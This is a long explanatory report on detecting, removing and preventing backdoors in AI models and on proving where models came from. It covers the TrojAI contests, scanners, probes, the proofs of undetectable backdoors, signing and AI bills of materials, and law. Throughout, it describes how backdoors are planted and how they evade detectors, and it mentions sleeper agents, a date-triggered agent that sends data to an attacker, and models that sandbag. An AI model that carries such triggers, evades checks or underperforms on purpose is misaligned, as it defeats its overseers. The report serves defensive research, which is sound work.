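Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA assumed that a government agency would get a model from an outside supplier and want to check it automatically, without seeing how the supplier had trained it. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of contests for which NIST, the US standards institute, produced 19,264 models,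 about half with a backdoor. Research teams submitted detectors, which NIST ran on models the teams had never seen. The early contests used image classifiers, and the later ones included language models with up to 9 billion weights.

The main score, AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

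### Reconstructing a trigger

Trigger inversion starts from a suspected behaviour and works back to an input that causes it. For an image classifier f, the examiner takes some ordinary pictures x and searches for one small change δ that moves all of them into a chosen class t. The search minimises

average loss(f(x + δ), t) + λ × size(δ)

The loss is low when the model answers t, and λ controls how strongly the search favours small changes. The examiner starts with a random δ, calculates how each pixel affects the total, adjusts δ slightly and repeats. They do this for every class and compare the results. It normally takes a large change to make a model classify a whole set of pictures as speed-limit signs, so if a tiny patch is enough, the model probably has a backdoor.

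Triggers made of words are harder to search for because a word can't be adjusted slightly. One TrojAI team got around this by inserting a weighted blend of every token in the vocabulary and adjusting the weights. They then gradually forced the blend towards a single token, which was their best guess at part of the trigger.

For large language models, the same team searched for the payload instead. A model backdoored to write one fixed sentence has learned to follow each word of that sentence with the next, almost regardless of the prompt. The team's program, BAIT, adds each token in the vocabulary in turn to a set of ordinary prompts and lets the model continue. If one continuation stays nearly certain across all the prompts, BAIT flags the model. It averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older search methods. BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights, so the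 team could also test it on three closed OpenAI models it had fine-tuned. Because BAIT looks for a fixed sentence, it isn't suited to payloads that vary with the request, such as a security flaw tailored to each program.

Inversion can also be slow. In one contest, teams had ten minutes to check each object detector, but several existing scanners would have needed 50 hours on average. An attacker can make the search fail by changing how the model reacts to inputs close to the trigger, as one of the TrojAI teams showed with an attack called GRASP.

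### Analysing the weights

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's weights, without running the model. The examiner collects many clean models and many with planted backdoors, and computes statistics for each, such as the largest and average weight in each layer. The examiner then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart from these statistics and applies it to the suspect model. This is quick, but it works only if the sample models resemble the suspect model.

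Weights are hard to compare across models because the neurons in a layer can be in any order without affecting what the network does, so the same weight may be in a different place in each model. Sorting the weights before comparing them raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of digit classifiers. Detection is much easier when the suspect model is a fine-tuned copy of a known model, because the examiner can subtract the original weights and study only what changed.

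*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that needs no sample models. It calculates a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Khilar then trained backdoors to avoid the weights the method examines, as an attacker who knew which weights those were could do. The method failed on all 16 of these models. In eight of them, Khilar filled the avoided weights with random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time.

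### TrojAI's results

The table gives the best AUC from each contest for which Reese and colleagues list results, shown as a range where there was more than one. The two columns often cover different contests, so they are not a direct comparison of the methods.

| Type of model | Trigger inversion and related methods | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Object detectors | 0.93 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.96 |
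| Smaller language models for tasks such as question answering | 0.92 to 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Game-playing and navigation agents | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| Malware and network-traffic detectors | 0.71 to 0.99 | 0.72 to 0.99 |
| Large language models | 1.00 | Not listed |

Four detectors had perfect scores on the contest's large language models, yet the report concludes that these models are a "security crisis" for which traditional detection methods are obsolete. The perfect scores came from a test set of only 12 models, whose backdoors linked fixed triggers to fixed responses. Every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators later ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who gets many attempts.

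The same test on smaller question-answering models was more encouraging, with a typical drop in AUC of less than 0.05.

Reese and colleagues describe several other failures. Weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, probably because a backdoor can be spread thinly across the many weights of a large model. Detectors also tended to work poorly outside the contest they were built for. A method that worked on images needed a lot of rework before it could handle text, and a detector that did well in one image contest often did badly in another.

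False alarms were a problem throughout, partly because of what the report calls natural trojans. A clean model may learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating grass with cows, and a small patch that exploits the shortcut can change the model's answer just as a planted trigger would. An attacker could use this weakness, so the alarm has some value, but it doesn't prove that someone tampered with the model.

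### Microsoft's scanner for language models

TrojAI's teams usually had at least a few sample models to learn from. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs none and makes no assumption about the trigger or payload. It relies on three properties that Microsoft's researchers observed in backdoored models:

- The models memorise the poisoned examples unusually well and can be induced to repeat them.
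- A trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes its output much more predictable.
- Part of a trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often works too.

The scanner first prompts the model with only the markers that normally surround a chat message, which causes the model to produce fragments of its training data. The scanner then picks out distinctive strings from these fragments and ranks them by how closely their effects match those of a trigger. It doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because partial triggers often work.

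Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It recovered a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code.

Other researchers have tested two of these properties. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor. But such activations may be rarer after normal post-training, because clean training quickly removed them in Souly and colleagues' tests.

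Memorisation is less reliable when the trigger is a subject rather than a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that activated when a user seemed obsessed with a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. It asked for the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not have activated the backdoor. The paper's scoring method ranked this question second of the 512, between a string of digits and a piece of arithmetic. An investigator might have investigated the question, but could also have dismissed all three texts as noise.

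A trigger can also be something every conversation contains. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers trained an agent to send data to an attacker whenever its instructions gave a date in 2026. A scanner that searches for strange strings could easily overlook a date.

### Reading internal activity

When a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results:

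score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers the examiner sets by training on two kinds of examples, such as prompts with and without a trigger. A high score means the activations resemble those from the first kind.

In 2024 Anthropic researchers tested probes on sleeper-agent models like those of Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the probes predicted with an AUC above 0.99 when a model was about to misbehave. Some worked even though their training examples contained nothing about the trigger. This suggested that a developer could detect a backdoor as it activated without knowing its trigger.

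Reese and colleagues report later tests of probes on TrojAI's large language models, which showed that the result depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. Some of the clean prompts contained a decoy phrase, so that a probe could not succeed merely by detecting an inserted phrase. The best probe for each backdoor averaged an AUC of 0.998 when the payload always came straight after the trigger in the poisoned examples, but 0.865 when the payload came at a random point later in the text.

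A probe can also miss a backdoor because it measures the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger, a Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. Probes that identify language still classified the activations as English through most of the later layers. The activations contained the signal to switch, but in a form that these probes didn't measure.

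*LLM Forensics* (2026) split the activations of similar models into many features. Some of these distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the language switch. Turning off a feature that detects the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

A more basic limitation is that probes detect a backdoor only while it is active, so an examiner who doesn't know the trigger has nothing to measure before release. Probes are more useful as alarms on a model in use, where the attacker supplies the trigger.

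### Behavioural audits

In a behavioural audit, people or automated systems question a model and look for signs of a hidden aim. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) made this a game in which teams investigated a model with a planted objective. Whether a team succeeded depended on its access to the weights and training data. In Lamerton and Roger's audits of secret loyalties, auditors also learned far more from the training data than from conversations with the model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the game format to models that deliberately underperform.

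### False alarms

Suppose a scanner catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. A model-sharing site runs it on two million models, 100 of which are backdoored.

| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 1,999,900 | About 20,000 |

Only about one alarm in 200 is genuine. If half the models had backdoors, as in TrojAI's contests, about 99% of this scanner's alarms would be genuine. The scanner is equally accurate in both cases, so a good contest score is weak evidence that its alarms would be useful on a site like Hugging Face.

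For half the alarms to be genuine, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 21,000. A small test cannot establish a rate that low. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would do the same about one time in 18 (0.8¹³).

A site could run a second scanner on the flagged models. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 90 backdoored models and 200 clean ones would remain, few enough to investigate by hand. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) proposes this kind of combination, using weight differences, a trigger search, probes and an inspection of the model's outputs. But the mistakes may not be independent. A natural trojan, for instance, could mislead several methods that all look for small changes with large effects.

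The calculation is much more favourable for someone who examines one model for a good reason, such as evidence that an intruder had access to the training machines.

### Backdoors that no efficient examiner can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that better scanners cannot solve the problem completely. They showed that a company paid to train a customer's classifier can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient examiner will find. "Efficient" here roughly means that the examiner's work does not grow explosively as the attacker uses longer keys.

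The first construction uses digital signatures. The attacker creates a secret key for producing signatures and a public key for checking them, then adds a checking circuit to an ordinary classifier. The circuit treats part of each input as a message and another part, such as the faintest details of an image, as a signature. If the signature is valid for the message, the circuit changes the classifier's answer. Otherwise the classifier works normally.

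An attacker can plant a backdoor that activates only when an input carries a valid digital signature, and can sign any image by altering details too faint to notice. An examiner without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, so they will never find an input that activates the backdoor, however many they try. A proof of this covers any classifier and assumes only that nobody can forge signatures. But it applies only to an examiner who can do no more than query the model. Someone with the weights and architecture could see the circuit that checks signatures.

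The second construction also defeats an examiner who has the weights and the training data. It works on fewer kinds of model, mainly classifiers that calculate a fixed set of random features from each input and train only the final step. The attacker draws the random numbers that define these features from a distribution with a secret pattern, then uses the pattern to work out small changes to an input that flip the model's answer. Telling these numbers from ordinary random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The problem is related to lattices, which are mathematical structures used in some modern encryption.

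Neither proof shows that ordinary data poisoning can do the same to a language model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that it can't. Let S be a set of examples, each marked as containing the trigger or not, and let Train(S) be the model that results from poisoning with them. If the attack works, the model itself tells triggers from other inputs:

h(x) = 1 if the backdoor in Train(S) activates on x, and 0 otherwise

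A defender with as many marked examples as the attacker used can run the attacker's training procedure and recover the rule behind the trigger about as accurately as the backdoored model learned it. An attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

Kaneko tested triggers that depend on a secret in four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. Both stayed at chance when the secret was designed to be cryptographically hard to learn.

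The argument doesn't cover an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an attack that somebody noticed, so the result is more useful after an incident than before one. An examiner with an unfamiliar model has no such examples, and Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make them very hard to get.

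### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user can sometimes block a backdoor without finding it. The signature construction, for example, depends on an exact signature, so slightly blurring every image before it reaches the classifier would probably destroy the signature. One TrojAI team used blurring against ordinary image triggers. Blurring also reduces accuracy somewhat on clean images.

In a few cases there is a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, so that for any r

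f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

A user can get an answer for an input x without triggering a backdoor by picking r at random, asking the model about x + r and r separately, and subtracting the second answer from the first. The random r scrambles any trigger in x, so the backdoor almost certainly stays dormant, even if no one suspects it exists. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the final answer is wrong at most 2% of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues proved results of this kind in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025). The method works only when the correct answers have a known mathematical structure, such as linearity, which most questions to a language model lack.

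Another approach is to retrain the model. A TrojAI method called SEAM first trains the model on clean examples with random labels until it forgets both its proper task and the backdoor. SEAM then restores the proper task with a small set of correctly labelled examples, which contain nothing that would restore the backdoor.

TrojAI scored such repairs by what it called fidelity, which multiplies the reduction in the attack by the share of ability that the model keeps:

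fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × ability after / ability before

A repair that cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 20% and preserved 90% of the model's ability would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For image classifiers, one method that corrects the activations while the model runs scored at least 0.94. The best result for large language models was 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. Even 0.52 overstates the repair's success, because the average included clean models, for which the first factor is automatically 1.

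Retraining can also backfire. When Hubinger and colleagues trained their sleeper agents against prompts that brought out bad behaviour, the models sometimes learned to recognise their triggers more precisely. A later method, targeted latent adversarial training, alters the model's activations to bring out a chosen kind of misbehaviour and trains the model to resist it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, this was better at removing backdoors when the trigger was unknown, though a developer still has to guess what kind of misbehaviour to train against.

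Developers can also leave the backdoor in place and block its effects. *SilentCall* describes a series of checks on an agent's actions that need neither the model's weights nor its training data. If an agent has no reason to send files to an unknown server, a check can stop it from doing so whatever the trigger was. This works best when the payload is a distinct action. A coding assistant that plants a subtle flaw is still writing code as the user asked, so the check would have to find the flaw itself.

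## Proving where data, code and models came from

Examiners do much better when they have a clean reference model or the training data, but then they need a reason to trust those too. Records made during development can provide part of that reason.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the one that somebody hashed earlier | Who made the earlier file, and whether it was sound |
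| Signature | Someone with a particular key or account approved the file | Whether that person was honest, and whether a thief had the key |
| Build attestation | A particular pipeline made the file from stated inputs | Whether the inputs were sound, and who controlled the pipeline |
| Bill of materials | What the product contains, according to whoever wrote the list | Whether the list is true and complete |

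None of these records shows that the inputs were sound. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that hashes and signatures only show whether a dataset matches the version its publisher released, so they miss any change made before publication.

### Signing a model

An attacker who replaces a file on a website can often replace the hash posted beside it too. A digital signature makes this harder because the publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

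A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine validly signed files from different versions. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, therefore recommends hashing every file, listing the hashes in a manifest and signing the manifest. The user checks the signature, hashes the files and compares the results with the manifest.

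Publishers also have to protect their private keys. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that expires within minutes, and a public log records the signature. An attacker who takes over the account can still sign. Anyone can also get a valid signature under their own name, so with the verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user must specify which identity should have signed the model.

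The Coalition for Secure AI advises developers to sign a model as soon as they create it, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. Users should check the signature just before loading the model. Signing eliminates the risk of a model-sharing site altering a model only for users who check the signature and know whose to expect, although the coalition describes the risk as completely eliminated. A stranger who takes over an abandoned account name can upload an unsigned model, and a program that doesn't require a signature will load it.

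Some publishers have started signing their models. NVIDIA says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, says it has integrated its signing standard into Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site. Records of a model's origin on Hugging Face are often incomplete and rarely signed, according to research cited by Cesarano and Monperrus. These sources track signing by publishers, which is little evidence of how many users check the signatures.

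### Attesting to a build

A signature shows who approved a file, and a build attestation also records how the file was made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used standard for such attestations. Its Build track has three levels above Level 0.

- **Level 1:** the build produces a record of its process and main inputs. This catches honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version, but an attacker can easily forge the record.
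- **Level 2:** a hosted build service creates and signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build.
- **Level 3:** the service also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps. This protects against tampering during the build.

The attack on Ultralytics shows why the third level's isolation matters, since the attacker put malicious code into a cache that later builds reused. Isolation would not have stopped the signed malicious release of LiteLLM in October 2026, the second of that year's two attacks on the project, because the attacker had changed which repository the pipeline used. An accurate attestation would have named the wrong repository, but it would have revealed the attack only if someone had compared that name with the right one.

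Attestation is less developed for models. The Coalition for Secure AI describes three stages of maturity: signing a model, linking its signature to those of the models and data it came from, and attaching detailed claims that a program can check against a company's rules. In September 2025 the OpenSSF's signing tool supported the first stage, and its developers planned to add signed records of origin later.

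Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the existing formats also leave out decisions that affect which model a company releases. If a company trains ten versions and releases the one that passes a safety threshold, changing the threshold may change which version it releases, even if every training input stays the same.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program, so that a company can quickly check whether it uses one found to be dangerous. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA and its partners issued in July 2026, gives a new list of what an SBOM should contain. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also lists models and datasets.

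In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published about 50 elements for an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). They include hashes of the model and its datasets, the models it was derived from, how the developer collected and processed the data, and a signature from the AIBOM's author. An author who can't obtain a model's hash should mark it as unknown. The elements are voluntary, and the group says an AIBOM is not enough unless it is connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

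Widely used AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) could have helped after researchers found child abuse images in LAION-5B, when nobody could list the models trained on it. But the developers of those models would have had to disclose their training data. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, note that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and its history as trade secrets. The most widely used models would therefore often have the least informative entries. Friedman and Leiserson would still keep the fields and record each gap as a "known unknown", hoping that customers start asking about it.

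They also criticise the G7 list for calling its elements "minimum" when they are optional, and say that some, such as "security controls", are too vague for a computer to process. Two data formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already describe AI components, and several companies sell tools that produce AIBOMs. There is still no agreement on what every AIBOM must contain, and AIBOMs are only beginning to be used in practice.

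### Following one dataset and one model

Suppose a company makes an assistant for a hospital. It buys 20,000 worked examples from a contractor, downloads an open model, trains it on the examples, quantizes it and delivers it. Even if everyone keeps perfect records, the company and the hospital still have to trust several people and machines.

| Step | Record | What someone still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
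| The contractor supplies the examples | The contractor's signature on the dataset's hash | The people who wrote the examples and any model they used |
| The company downloads the model | The developer's signature on all the files | The developer's training process and the security of its account |
| The company filters the examples | A log with hashes from before and after | The filter's ability to recognise harmful examples |
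| The company trains the model | An attestation naming the code, data, original model and result | The training machines and whoever controls them |
| The company quantizes the model | An attestation that anyone with the files can check by repeating the step | The behaviour of the new file, which needs its own tests |
| The hospital receives the assistant | A signed AIBOM | The company's word that the list is complete |

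If the contractor used a compromised model to write the examples and hid a preference in them, as in *Phantom Transfer*, every hash would still match and every signature would still be valid. Once somebody discovered the problem, the company could use the records to find every model trained on that batch.

The filter that screens training data for malicious examples is a weak point because a log can show that it ran but not that it worked. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing it by planting known malicious examples that it ought to catch. If they get through, someone may have tampered with the filter. The test covers only the kinds of poisoned data the company thought to plant.

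### Checking that weights came from given data

Stronger evidence would let an outsider check that a particular dataset produced a particular model. For ordinary software, an outsider can do the equivalent check by repeating the build and comparing hashes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends the same method for AI models, but it rarely works for training, because rounding differences normally produce different weights even when nobody has tampered with anything. Cesarano and Monperrus add that updating a driver, an operating system or a shared software image can also change the arithmetic.

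One proposal is to divide the process of making a model into parts. Preparing the data, converting files and quantizing usually give identical results each time, so an outsider can repeat those steps and compare hashes. Only the training step then needs a different kind of evidence. Engineers may also be able to make training repeatable, as ByteDance's engineers did when looking for faulty chips. An outsider would probably still need the same type of chip and the same software to get the same result.

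Repeating a whole training run takes as much compute as the original, so it makes sense to check samples. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a "proof of training data". The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and gives the verifier these checkpoints, the training code and the data. The verifier repeats the training for some of the segments between checkpoints and checks that each result is close to the next checkpoint.

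Choi and colleagues add two checks that need less computation. The developer has to commit in advance to the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data, which prevents the developer from searching for an order with some hidden effect. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint fits the examples from the preceding segment unusually well, as models temporarily do with examples they have just seen. If it doesn't, the developer probably didn't train on those examples.

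Sampling is good at catching large lies. If the developer falsified a share q of the segments and the verifier repeats s of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − q)^s

If 100 of a training run's 1,000 segments are false, a verifier who repeats 20 at random has about an 88% chance of catching at least one. If only one segment is false, the chance falls to 2%. A backdoor may need only a few hundred poisoned documents, and a developer who wanted to hide them could put them all in one segment. The check for recently seen examples wouldn't help much, because the verifier can't test for documents that nobody has disclosed.

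Spreading the documents out might also hide them, because each sampled segment would contain at most one or two, and their effect might be smaller than the rounding differences the verifier has to tolerate. Exactly repeatable training would remove the need for that tolerance, so the verifier could detect the change caused by any undisclosed document in a sampled segment. Banerjee and Aarne call for more research on repeatable training because auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out tampering.

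They also consider saving the model's full state at every update, along with the data and settings used, but acknowledge that storage would be a major problem. For a model with 32 billion weights at two bytes each, saving the weights alone for 100,000 updates would take 6.4 million gigabytes.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A proof of training data requires the developer to show its data and weights to a verifier, which most companies would refuse to do. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The developer publishes a commitment, similar to a hash, to the data and another to the weights. It then produces a mathematical proof that running the stated training procedure on that data yields those weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data or the weights.

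The difficulty is that these proofs take a long time to produce. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues presented in 2024, took 15 minutes to prove one update, based on 16 images, of an image classifier with 10 million weights. The proof was 1.63 megabytes, and checking it took 130 milliseconds regardless of how many updates it covered. At that speed, a run of 100,000 updates would take almost three years to prove. The larger version of Olmo 3 has 3,200 times as many weights, and each of its updates covers far more data. Faster methods could make such proofs practical for small models or short fine-tuning runs well before they are practical for pretraining.

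Even a perfect proof would only establish which data the developer used. If the committed dataset contained poison, the proof would still be valid.

### Confidential computing and physical attacks

Confidential computing relies on hardware instead of a proof that takes a lot of computation. A processor encrypts the memory of a protected program so that the machine's owner cannot read it. The processor also hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. A remote user checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. Intel and AMD make processors that can do this, and Nvidia has extended it to some of its GPUs.

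In principle, an approved training program could run in this protected mode and record the hashes of the data it read and the weights it produced. The user would then trust the chip's manufacturer and the program's code instead of the developer's word. Cesarano and Monperrus consider this promising but say it does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a similar check for models in use, in which hardware would periodically confirm that the weights being served match an approved hash.

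Researchers have broken these protections using physical access to a machine. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that places a device costing less than $1,000 to build between a server's memory and its motherboard. The memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, so the researchers could infer secrets by watching the memory traffic. They recovered keys that Intel processors use for attestation and used them to forge valid attestations. They could also make an unprotected AI program appear to be running on an Nvidia GPU in protected mode. Battering RAM, an attack from the same autumn, used a device costing about $50 to defeat Intel and AMD protections on servers with an older type of memory.

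Intel and AMD consider physical attacks like these outside the scope of the protections. That may be acceptable to a customer who mainly fears remote hackers, but it is a serious gap when an outsider wants to check a developer's claims, because the developer or its cloud provider has physical access to the machines. An executive who wanted to hide a secret loyalty could order staff to modify a server. Inspectors could reduce the risk by sealing the servers and checking the seals, but then the evidence depends on the inspectors as well as the chip.

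### Official guidance and legal duties

In guidance updated in March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its international partners advise organisations to require an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) and a software bill of materials (SBOM) from suppliers. They also recommend testing outside data on isolated machines and keeping a register of approved model versions. They suggest training several models on different datasets and comparing them, since a poisoned dataset may make one model stand out, but acknowledge that this may be impractical for lower-risk uses. Organisations decide which of these measures to adopt.

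The guidance matches its risks to two classifications that give investigators a common vocabulary. One, from NIST, groups attacks on AI largely by the attacker's aim, so it has several codes for poisoning a model. The other is ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, including supply-chain compromise, maintained by the non-profit research organisation MITRE. The guidance gives poor or biased data no NIST code because it is "not an intentional attack". A company that used only these classifications to list its risks could therefore overlook unintentional weaknesses.

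Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to have appropriate measures against data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. Annex IV requires documentation of the training data and its origin, as Friedman and Leiserson note, but not an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts the voluntary G7 list with the Act's duties, which will be binding once in effect. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it.

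Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply to a general-purpose model merely because it is powerful. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models but does not mention poisoning.

Two sections of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 address tampering with AI systems. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the defence secretary to adopt a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days, covering threats including model tampering and supply-chain attacks. It also requires a report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on gaps in the department's defences. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework that covers insiders, counterfeit parts and data poisoning, and requires the department to make its contractors follow it. The section defines AI technology to include weights, training data and the software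 used to test whether a model is trustworthy.

Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) argues that these provisions could help the department prepare for outsiders or insiders who poison a model's training data. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) separately directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by other countries.

Section 1513 sets rules for contractors in advance, while the laws used against Anthropic let the government exclude a supplier it considers a risk. The department must weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development, so the final rules could be strict or weak.

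California's SB 53 covers the integrity of AI models only narrowly. Large developers of the most capable models must publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and unauthorised modification. They must also report unauthorised modification of weights if it results in death or injury. The law doesn't mention poisoned training data. Unknowingly training on such data is unlikely to count as unauthorised modification, because the developer authorised the training run that changed the weights. New York's legislators revised their RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow California's law closely, so it probably has similar limits.

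### RAND's framework and the gap for integrity

*Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024, gives companies a detailed guide to preventing the theft of weights. It describes 38 ways of stealing them and defines five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the last. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent guide for tampering and want NIST to adapt RAND's top three levels.

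| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | About 10 people and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | About 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

Parts of an integrity framework now exist. SLSA defines levels of protection against tampering, and its latest version covers source code as well as builds, but it applies only to software. Section 1513 requires protection in proportion to the danger from theft or tampering, but it concerns defence contractors. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of a broader AI security profile, which is organised by desired results rather than by attacker strength. None of these specifies what the developer of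 a leading model would have to do against each type of attack to keep a given attacker from tampering with the model.

RAND's levels may also be harder to apply to tampering than Banerjee and Aarne suggest. An attacker generally needs more people and money to break into a better-protected company, but someone who poisons public web text doesn't have to break in and may need very little money. A company could meet the highest standard for protecting its network and still train on poisoned text. An integrity framework would need separate requirements for outside data, or a different way of measuring the attacker's strength.

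### Four policy proposals

Besides the NIST standards, Banerjee and Aarne propose three other measures for the US government.

The first is a programme of mock attacks on AI companies. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break in, and private security firms would try to poison models on separate test systems. One or two companies would volunteer for a pilot, and by the third year participation could become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to simulate poisoning during pretraining, or whether attacks on test systems would be realistic enough. The programme could also create a new risk, because intelligence staff would learn how to break into the companies, and a government might itself want a secretly loyal model.

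Banerjee and Aarne also want a centre where AI developers, cloud companies and security agencies can share information about attacks. The government's AI Action Plan already calls for such a centre for critical infrastructure, but they would include the companies that build leading models. Those companies would need legal protection, since competition law might otherwise discourage them from sharing details of poisoning attacks.

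Finally, they propose research programmes under agencies such as DARPA and IARPA on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and using models that may be compromised. They cite TrojAI as a precedent for the detection research. TrojAI's difficulties with large language models support the case for more research, but also suggest that results may take years.

A serious objection to any strict standard is that it slows work and adds expense. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their security measures impose "significant productivity taxes" that discourage companies from adopting them. They hope that research will make the measures easier to use. A company competing closely with rivals may still be unwilling to wait for extra approvals or buy storage for detailed records, particularly when its customers can't see the benefit.

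Banerjee and Aarne say market incentives alone are unlikely to produce enough investment in integrity, yet the voluntary standards they propose would leave companies free to choose their protections. They expect government purchasing to provide the missing incentive. This could work for companies that depend on federal contracts, but much less well for a developer whose revenue comes mostly from consumers or from other countries.

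Friedman and Leiserson suggest first making suppliers legally responsible for knowing what is in their AI systems and being able to answer questions about it, without yet having to publish an AIBOM. The payment card industry already requires companies to keep a similar inventory of their software. Customers would have to rely on a supplier's word that the records exist, though contract law and penalties for false claims to the government would give suppliers a reason to be truthful. Friedman and Leiserson would require a full AIBOM only once industry and government had agreed on what it should contain, because they fear that an earlier requirement would lead to incompatible documents and drive companies to oppose the idea altogether.
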